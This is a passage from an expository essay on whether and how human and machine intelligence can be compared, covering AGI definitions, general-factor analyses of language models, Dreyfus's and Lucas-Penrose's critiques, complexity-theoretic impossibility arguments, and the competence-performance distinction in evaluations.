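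This dispute affects Hendrycks and colleagues less than their use of an ordinary average suggests. No domain can score more than 100 percent, so the average, like the other means, reaches 100 only when every domain does. Their definition of AGI therefore doesn't let strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, although their measure of progress does. They warn that a system with a total of 90 percent but zero for memory storage would be severely limited, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. That seems right, because readers can then see that memory is missing and decide how much it matters.

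### Does a human list fit a machine?

Factor analysis shows which abilities vary together across people. Machine abilities may not group in the same way, so a list of abilities based on human differences could lead researchers to measure the wrong things. The AI researcher François Chollet avoids this problem by defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, which requires no such list.

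Krakauer reports that across 19 models and five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, a single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation, far more than in people. Much of that may be because newer models are better at everything. On a set of four tests, the share was 92 percent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among four released after companies began training models specifically for reasoning. Krakauer cautions that the samples are small, and four models are too few to establish a trend. Still, the figures suggest that the relations between a machine's abilities can change within a couple of years as developers change their methods.

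Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only example of general intelligence we have, so human abilities are the natural place to start. They also anticipate part of the objection by not assuming that fluid reasoning predicts performance on other mental tests in machines as strongly as it does in people. They give every domain the same weight because they don't know which abilities matter most in an AI system, and they agree that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights are still a choice, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the psychological theory does not settle the weights, the adapted tests, the memory conditions or the method of adding up scores.

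Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind distinguish more sharply between what a system does and how it does it. They measure how well a machine keeps track of information over time, whether or not it has anything like the human brain's short-term and long-term stores. Hendrycks and colleagues disable external tools for their memory tests, while DeepMind lets a system use whatever tools are built in. A system that kept good notes could therefore do well on DeepMind's memory tests and still score 0 percent on the Hendrycks scale. DeepMind's approach to memory is better suited to machines because it allows for memory that works in an unfamiliar way.

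Some machine abilities have no human counterpart, such as sensing distance with lasers or taking in text directly, without seeing it. For text, Burnell and colleagues propose that an AGI should understand a passage at least as well as a person reading it on a page.

None of this shows that a score on a human test means the same thing for a machine. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a score can accurately describe how a model did on a test without predicting what it will do elsewhere. In one comparison, ranking models by their results on human psychological tests did not reproduce their ranking by behavior on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those are attitudes, so the finding doesn't directly undermine a memory test, but someone still has to check whether the memory test predicts performance on other tasks. Burnell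 and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

The list is easiest to defend as a set of functions that a mind has to perform. A machine that can't retain what it learns from one day to the next will fail at many human tasks, whatever its memory is made of. It is much less clear why a general intelligence should need to draw many circles with a mouse in 20 seconds, which is a sample task for an ability worth 1 percent of the Hendrycks score.

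## The view that intelligence has no single scale

The first two views measure machines against people. Chen and colleagues ask whether a model matches an individual person, and Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether it has a person's faculties. Two papers from February 2026 reject that standard for different reasons. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence has too many dimensions for anyone to rank people and machines on one scale.

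### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, say people call human intelligence general because an ordinary educated adult can do many different things and because people can train for almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They find both reasons circular, because "almost anything" means the things people do.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen is about as well adapted to chess as a human can be, yet it is no longer very hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They explain both this and Moravec's paradox by the fact that evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world. People have trouble noticing the abilities that evolution left out.

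The chess example proves less than those who cite it think, because nobody has worked out perfect play, so the programs are also good only in comparison with other players. It is still a useful reminder that there is no reason for a machine's improvement to stop at the best human score.

### Hassabis's reply to LeCun

LeCun had already made this case on a podcast in December 2025. He said people "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to search many lines of play at once. Demis Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

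Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis makes the weaker claim that the brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He compares brains and large AI models to Turing machines, idealized computers with unlimited memory. He also finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

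Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible black-and-white pictures made of 20 by 20 dots. Nearly all rules for sorting these pictures into two groups can't be written more briefly than by listing the group for every picture, so no brain or computer could learn them.

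Hassabis's comparison with Turing machines doesn't help much. With unlimited time and memory, a desktop computer from the 1990s could run any learning program ever written, so it would also be general by that standard. His remark about the 747 is more persuasive, because people did not evolve to design aircraft. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but that range would have to be very broad to include aeronautics.

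### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, citing a 1997 paper by David Wolpert and William Macready. According to the theorem, no method of learning or searching does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

For example, suppose four boxes each contain a red or a blue ball, which makes 16 possible arrangements. A player opens three boxes and guesses the color in the fourth. Whatever the first three contain, exactly two arrangements remain, one with red in the last box and one with blue. Guessing the color seen more often, guessing the color seen less often, and always guessing red are therefore each right in 8 of the 16 arrangements.

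The result depends on counting all 16 arrangements equally. If the boxes come from a factory that usually fills a whole set with one color, guessing the more common color will almost always win. The real world is more like the factory. Objects keep their shape, neighboring dots in a photograph tend to match, and past events help predict future ones. The theorem allows a single method to beat every rival on all the problems anyone cares about, as long as it does worse on enough of the patternless ones.

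The theorem supports the claim, which Goldfeder and colleagues also make, that a learner has to assume something about the problems it will meet. Hassabis accepts this and agrees that any finite system must specialize to some degree. The theorem doesn't determine how narrow the assumptions have to be, and it doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible in any sense that matters in practice.

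Their separate argument from limited resources is better. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over endlessly many tasks has almost none for each, so they would give protein folding and laundry folding to different systems. They point to AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein structures by focusing on that one problem. They also cite evidence that training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at some of them.

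But learning one task can also help with others. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that language models trained on fairly unselected web text overtook specialized programs at many language tasks. Whether a generalist or a specialist performs better has to be tested case by case.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of AGI. They define this as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new skills.

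They think a good definition must be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that the existing ones fail. In their view, Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent because they call a system general if it matches an adult, even though an adult isn't general. OpenAI's charter definition isn't measurable, because testing it would require an ever-growing list of jobs. Learning speed has an advantage here, since a tester can make up a new task instead of listing every old one.

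The proposal has gaps, though. It still measures systems against people, because a system has to exceed them. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful. They mostly discuss learning speed in terms of time rather than the amount of practice, which favors machines that can practice in simulation. AlphaGo, for example, learned quickly because a computer can get through practice games fast, but it played far more games against itself than a professional plays in a career.

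### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, object to what they call the linear model, the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. This assumption underlies the common story in which AI progresses from narrow programs to human level and then to superintelligence. Any graph of intelligence rising over time also needs such a scale for its vertical axis. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar complaint about existing measures, since someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

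They have three complaints about "human level" as a standard:

- It shifts, as it did when computers mastered chess.
- It is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh strengths against weaknesses. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different number. Fourati's change of formula, which more than halved GPT-5's score, is a good example.
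- It is centered on humans. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and a dolphin could just as unfairly mark people down for being unable to echolocate.

People who hold this view treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. The wider the range of goals and environments in which this capacity works, the more general the intelligence. Since there is no correct way to list and weight all possible goals, they see no correct way to reduce intelligence to one number.

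This argument doesn't rule out every ranking. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten of the Hendrycks domains, so it ranks higher however the domains are weighted. The weights matter when each side is better at something, as with a person and a language model.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence more familiar or more strange depending on how much it thinks like us. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either. A system can also be outwardly familiar, giving the answers a person would, while reaching them by unfamiliar means.

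If AI is strange in this sense, its mistakes will often look absurd to us. For example, an image classifier can mislabel a photograph that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Some critics took the errors as proof that classifiers don't understand what they are labeling, but people also fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

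People who hold this view conclude that an absurd error does not, on its own, disprove great ability. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not prove that a machine has broad ability. Such scores may go along with other abilities in people, but that does not show that they do in machines.

This is a fair rule for both sides, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't say how many failures should count against a system. Mistaking one strawberry for a toy poodle is little evidence against a system, but a travel assistant that invents a tram line on every third trip is bad at planning trips, however strange its intelligence is.

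### The g factor in people

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is real and unified, even in people. They draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that human abilities are separate and only weakly related. However, test results count against a weak relation, because they show the correlations that led Spearman to propose g.

Krakauer reports that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. The general factor also strongly predicts job performance, education and health. A single score for people is therefore far from arbitrary, though it leaves out a lot.

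Psychologists still disagree about what g is. It could be a single capacity that improves performance on everything, but Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without one. If every test draws on many small abilities, any two tests will probably share some, and their scores will correlate. Abilities may also strengthen one another during development, as when reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can therefore accept the correlations and still deny that a single ability causes them.

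### The general factor in language models

Language models' scores on different tests also correlate. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, the median correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on ten tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation.

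Some analyses find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis of 29 models that separated comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, although the three were correlated.

Epoch AI warns that some of the agreement between test scores comes from comparing old models with new ones, which are better at nearly everything. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. This lowered the general factor's share of the variation on five tests from 90 to 77 percent, which is still higher than the 40 to 60 percent typical of people, though the sample was small.

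When Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as a sign that improving one ability comes at the expense of another. But the five tests counted almost equally toward the general factor, so subtracting it is close to subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, and for five tests that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

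*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 openly available models on six tests, provides better evidence of trade-offs. Hardy and colleagues found a strong general factor that rose reliably with model size, along with a separate factor for each test. Models set up to follow instructions did better on the instruction-following factor but worse on the one for "soft reasoning", though the second estimate was much less stable. When they ranked the models by the general factor alone, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent remained in the top 1 percent.

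As with g, the correlations don't show what causes them. Epoch AI describes two possible causes, which would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want all of them.

Epoch AI found one hint of the contingent world, a weaker second factor it called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models of the time were at one end of this factor, relatively good at multi-step computer tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. An unusual test that developers hadn't prepared for would be a better check, and the picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used may be close to that. Scores on the puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average score on standard tests, but the comparison covered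 at most ten models.

### People and models on the same scale

Even a perfect general factor among models wouldn't show that people belong on the same scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives an example. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, skilled people without specialist training scored 22 percent, which is worse than guessing. Experts scored 81 percent and the best model 95 percent. On abstract visual puzzles, most people scored almost perfectly while many models did badly. People and models rank differently on the two kinds of task, so a single score for each can't reproduce both rankings.

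The lab therefore gave each person and model four scores. It estimated that at the end of August 2026 the leading models outscored every human group in scientific knowledge, but human experts were still ahead in fluid reasoning. The exact positions are uncertain because only 6 percent of the possible scores were available. The lab expected models to catch up with experts in fluid reasoning by spring 2027.

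Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and models also struggle with different parts of the same task. In one game, players open boxes to find hidden tokens and try not to search the same box needlessly. The 11 human participants averaged 0.90 out of 1 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had a record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version.

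Across all the tests, eight of the ten models had patterns of difficulty that were unrelated to people's or tended toward the opposite, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, resembled people about as closely as people resembled one another. They were also the top two models in the study, so models may be becoming less strange as they become more capable, at least in where they fail.

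## The view that human thinking is a different kind of thing

People who hold the fourth view think that a gap between humans and machines would remain no matter how familiar machines become. They believe human thinking comes from a skilled body, from life in a society, or from something that no computer could reproduce or learn.

Some people who hold this view also predict that machines will fail at particular tasks, and comparing performance can test only those predictions. Searle made no such prediction when he complained that Deep Blue didn't worry about its next move, and neither did Feser in his comparison with stage magic. Both denied only that success amounts to thinking.

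### Skill, relevance and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI research in his 1965 report *Alchemy and AI* and expanded his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). At the time, many researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, and some, including Herbert Simon, believed that people think in much the same way. Dreyfus thought that people rely on rules mainly as beginners and stop using them as they become skilled.

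*Mind over Machine* (1986), which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, describes five stages of learning a skill. A novice driver changes gear at whatever speed the instructor has named. A proficient driver senses on a wet bend that the car is going too fast, then decides what to do about it. An expert lifts off the pedal without having to decide. The brothers also had an international chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him at about one per second. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong players don't need much deliberate analysis to find good moves, but the test involved only one player, and he could have been following rules without being aware of them.

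Dreyfus's argument about relevance is harder to answer. Someone betting on a horse race usually needs to know the horse's age, past results and jockey. Occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to a plant growing near the track, or that the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. A person who hears about the quarrel can tell that it might matter. A programmer could add a rule about quarrels, but the program would then need another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and live in a familiar world, so some things already matter to them.

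The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar difficulty, the frame problem, which is roughly how to work out what a new fact changes without checking every belief. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, observes that the problem is computationally intractable in general, but that Fodor's argument doesn't claim people always solve it exactly. A machine might therefore only need to handle it as well as people do.

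Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but programmers don't give learning systems rules of that kind. AlphaGo's programmers never wrote down what makes a Go move promising, and the program learned it from games. A language model can likewise explain why a jockey's quarrel might affect a race, though no engineer wrote a rule about jockeys. The computer does follow exact instructions, but they specify arithmetic on the numbers inside the model, not how to reason about racing. Dreyfus himself accepted this distinction, pointing out that planets don't solve the equations that describe their motion.

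Dreyfus therefore made a different argument against neural networks in the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*. A network learns from examples, and any set of examples can be generalized in many ways. He argued that to generalize as people do, a network would have to share our needs and emotions and have a body much like ours.

Language models have done far better than this view predicts. The likely reason is that they learn from text written by people with bodies, and what mattered to those people shaped what they wrote. If so, the models should be worst at judging what is relevant in matters people rarely put into words, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. The evidence on robots is relevant to this prediction.

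A defender of Dreyfus can still say that people acquire their skills differently from AI systems. *The New Associationism* (2026), which treats deep learning as a possible model of human learning, acknowledges that AI systems train on vastly more data than anyone encounters, use learning methods with no known biological counterpart, and fail in ways that people don't. These are good reasons to doubt that people and AI systems learn by the same methods, but they don't show that a machine needs a body to judge what is relevant, even if people do.

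### Intelligence that belongs to groups

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia, describe human intelligence as "social, embodied and collective". They argue that all human thought depends on what other people have made. Someone planning four days in Lisbon, for example, relies on a language, a map and a tram timetable that others produced. Scientists depend on shared methods and peer review, and groups can outperform their most able members if they communicate well and bring different perspectives. On this view, a test that compares a machine with one person leaves out most of what makes people intelligent. They say AI systems process information in isolation and don't cooperate or negotiate meaning.

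They add that the text used to train models represents only a small part of humanity. About 80 percent of online content is in ten languages, while people speak more than 7,000.

The claim about isolation is out of date. Developers now run agents in large teams that divide up a job, exchange messages and build on one another's results. These teams may have nothing like friendship or a shared morality, but they do coordinate, and researchers can test how well. The point about languages is a good reason to expect models to serve some cultures badly, but it doesn't make a model less intelligent than a person, since most people know only a few languages. If a machine had to match the combined knowledge of eight billion people to count as intelligent, no individual person would count either.

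The comparison should therefore be like with like. If a team of agents solves a problem, the right human baseline may be a research group with a library and several months to work, rather than a single professor.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reach a more radical conclusion from similar premises. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents at all. A market price, for example, condenses many facts about production and demand into one number, which buyers can use without knowing those facts. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of human writing, losing some detail, and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the work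 of the people who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues suggest that we take the chatbot for an agent because people have always used invented characters, from Hercules to Peter Rabbit, to pass on information.

They contrast this with how people and other animals act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set new goals. Without those abilities there would be no culture to pass on. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't have them too, since human brains do. But they deny that more data and computing power will turn large models into agents.

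But something can be both a cultural technology and an agent. A schoolteacher, for example, is an agent who spends all day passing on other people's discoveries. Once a language model has a harness that lets it run an experiment, look at the result and change its plan, it begins to do some of the things on Farrell and colleagues' list. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper that builds on their work, calls it a category error to regard large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". That may be right about motivation, but a system with no motives of its own could still do the work someone gives it.

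Farrell and colleagues predict that models will be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, which researchers can check. That is a sensible default for any system that learns from examples, including people, so the important measurement is how steeply accuracy falls. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are evidence against a stronger reading, that models can only pass on what people already know. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger predict, less specifically, that machines will fall short where norms and emotional cues matter. That prediction is testable, but no test score could refute their claim that models merely approximate language without understanding it.

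Both groups also make it harder to compare people with machines. *Integrating levels of explanation*, an agenda for cognitive science, describes growing evidence that human cognition is spread across brains, bodies, artifacts, social groups and cultures. If a notebook can be part of how someone thinks, so can a language model, and then the person and the machine being compared overlap. Farrell and colleagues propose "society-like" groups of models that would hold different perspectives and debate one another.

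### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Other supporters of this view have looked for a mathematical proof. The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that a theorem published by the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931 shows that minds are not machines. The argument runs as follows:

1. A machine has a fixed set of starting assumptions and a fixed set of operations. With enough time and paper, someone could write these down as axioms and rules of inference. The arithmetical statements the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system.
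2. Suppose that this system can do simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a formula that in effect says "This formula is unprovable in this system."
3. If the system could prove the formula, it could also verify that proof by arithmetic, and so prove that the formula is provable. It would then contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove the formula.
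4. Since that is exactly what the formula says, the formula is true.
5. A person can follow this reasoning and see that the formula is true, but the machine can't produce it as true. So the person is not that machine.

An engineer could add the formula to the machine's axioms, but this would create a new machine with a new unprovable formula. The same happens if the engineer programs the machine to keep adding such formulas forever, because that instruction is itself a rule that Gödel's method also covers. Turing had already objected that a person could beat only one machine at a time this way. Lucas replied that the issue is whether the mind is the same as some machine, and that one difference is enough to rule out each candidate.

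The fifth step is the disputed one. Gödel proved only that *if* the system is consistent, then the formula is true, and a machine with enough arithmetic can prove that much about itself. A person gains an advantage only by knowing that the system is consistent. This seems harder to know than the consistency of ordinary arithmetic, because the system is supposed to describe all of the person's own mathematical reasoning. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if we are such systems, we can't prove ours either. Lucas admitted that there is "no absolute proof" of a machine's consistency, and that we can only examine it to see whether it appears consistent.

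The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes Lucas's attempts to close this gap. Lucas said that people do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and give them up. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a truly inconsistent person would be willing to believe anything. Lucas later suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

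None of this shows that we know we are consistent, as the argument requires. Even if we have to assume that we are, we could be wrong. An inconsistency could also go unnoticed for years without leading anyone to absurd beliefs. The logician Gottlob Frege spent much of his career deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that these laws led to a contradiction.

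Paul Benacerraf found a different weakness in 1967. Even if our reasoning is consistent, the system that describes it may be so complicated that we could never construct its Gödel formula, let alone see that it is true. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help. C. H. Whiteley had earlier applied the same kind of argument to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that this is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Since Lucas has a mind, being unable to assert such a truth evidently doesn't show that something lacks one.

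The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and went on to claim that explaining the mind might require new physics. According to a passage quoted in *Paradigms for computation*, Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" procedure, one they could know gives only true results. The word "knowably" allows for Benacerraf's possibility that mathematicians could be following a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound, or one that is very slightly unsound.

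Lucas predicted a specific failure, that no consistent machine can prove its own Gödel formula. But nobody has shown that people can do the equivalent for whatever system describes them. Lucas also expected that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behavior, but not one that simulates all of it. His argument therefore never implied that computers would fail at difficult open problems, so the proofs of 2026 don't refute it. What those proofs refute is the looser conclusion that computers can't do mathematics, which *Paradigms for computation* says many people drew from Gödel.

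### Is human behavior too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), the most recent attempt at a proof, allows that thinking may be a form of computation. It argues that engineers still couldn't produce a human-like system by training it on data, because that would take an astronomical amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. In their formal version, n measures the size of a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and Bₛ contains the human-like ones for situation s. Given a limit K on the length of the program, Dr. Ingenia must find an algorithm A for which

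Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the algorithm does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behavior picked at random would be human-like. If people might do any of 50 things out of a possible 1,000, that probability is 5 percent, and the algorithm only has to beat it by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get bigger, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to find such an algorithm with probability δ(n), which may shrink in the same gradual way.

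The other assumptions are equally generous. Her data contain no errors or bias, she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and she knows that a suitable algorithm exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

Here, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For n = 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰. The team's result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, is that her problem is intractable. Like most results of this kind, it relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently.

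The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The data are strings of n zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to determine which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these data several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If one of them clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, it almost certainly doesn't. She would then have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Because that problem is intractable, she can't have a fast learning method.

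Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in the distribution D. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a description of how people behave, but in their proof the learning method receives data from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem they themselves say has no special connection to human cognition. A method could learn human behavior well and still be useless on those data. The proof works only if the method must succeed on every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method is likely to do that.

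Human behavior follows patterns. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes they look at have the regular structure of natural images. A learning method can exploit these regularities, just as someone guessing the colors in four boxes can use the fact that the factory usually fills all four with one color.

The proof uses no facts about people, so it would apply equally well to other kinds of data. Guerzhoy substitutes ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The same reasoning would show that no computer could feasibly learn to label the photographs, but neural networks were labeling them well by 2012. It would even rule out learning to separate dark pictures from bright ones.

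Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behavior includes patterns that no method can learn. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the data include those written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. Some human behavior is unlearnable, such as the messages someone encrypts with a secret random key, but other people can't predict those either.

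This reply defeats the proof, but Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behavior is learnable. In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds that a physical process on Earth did produce human intelligence, so anyone who thinks no such process could feasibly do it must believe that something fantastically unlikely happened here. That is a fair point against a general claim of impossibility, but it has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't work by studying recordings of human behavior.

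Van Rooij and colleagues make the boldest prediction discussed here, that any system built in the next few decades will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" and that rigorous testing will reveal it. They also say that anyone who finds a system very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, so it is hard to see what result could count against them. Their formal definition measures likeness to people rather than ability. By that standard, AlphaGo's decisive 37th move could count as an error because it was unlike a human move. So even if their theorem were repaired, it would not show that machines must be worse than people at mathematics or anything else.

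A more modest argument in the same paper doesn't depend on the theorem. It is that you can't tell from matching behavior that two systems use the same method. For example, two programs can alphabetize the same list of names, one by repeatedly swapping neighboring names and the other by inserting each name into its place, and the finished list won't show which program produced it.

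## When a difference in scores shows a difference in ability

A student may fail an exam because of nerves despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating without knowing any of it. Psychologists and linguists therefore distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argued that researchers who compare people with machines had largely neglected this distinction.

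### Fair tests for different minds

Firestone borrows his method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favorite toys, but they have poor control of their hands, so this doesn't show that they fail to understand gravity. In puppet shows, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since the gap between Nim and humans remained even when he didn't have to speak, it probably reflected a difference in linguistic ability.

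Firestone describes three ways to do the same for machines, using experiments on image classifiers:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers, then looked for changes to a photograph that would still make them call a cat a dog. The altered cats now looked doglike to people too, who called them dogs after a brief glimpse.
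- **Give people the machine's limits.** Classifiers label some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** People recognize cropped pieces of a picture well until the pieces reach a certain size, then suddenly fail, while classifiers had seemed to decline gradually. But researchers had picked the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues picked them by testing machines, the machines showed the same sudden drop.

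One difference in scores could not be explained by eyesight or the choice of answers. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to classify two shapes as the same or different, which people find trivial, and all nine did little or no better than chance. This is good evidence that those networks lacked an ability, but not that machines in general lack it.

### Nested grammar and equal preparation

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, criticize researchers for applying the distinction in only one direction. Researchers look for hidden reasons when a language model succeeds, but treat its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call the second habit "auxiliary oversight" because it overlooks obstacles unrelated to the ability under test.

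In a sentence like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty," a reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys", although other nouns come in between. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few worked examples in the models' prompts to make up for this, the models did as well as people or better, and they handled deeper nesting than the people had faced.

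The reversal shows that the original gap was not evidence of a lack of grammatical ability, even though a few examples in a prompt are not exactly the same as practice with feedback and there were no human scores for the deepest sentences.

The wording of a question can also be an obstacle. Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar by asking them which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences. Models often did better when their probabilities were compared, because answering the question also requires the skill of judging sentences explicitly. Similarly, a model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed when it can write out its steps.

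A system's defenders can excuse any failure by blaming something other than the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and the models got worse. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models did badly without tools, so the drop didn't show that they were bad at analogies.

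Millière and Rathkopf accept an obstacle as an excuse for a low score only if it lowers the score and is separate from the ability in question. They think the most direct check is to look inside the model. A simpler check is to remove the obstacle. If a model that can count with a tool solves the shuffled puzzles, Webb's team is right that counting was the obstacle. Anyone who needs a job done will still care about performance, because the family will miss its train if a travel assistant gives it the wrong timetable, even if the assistant is able to find the right one.

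### The people in the baseline

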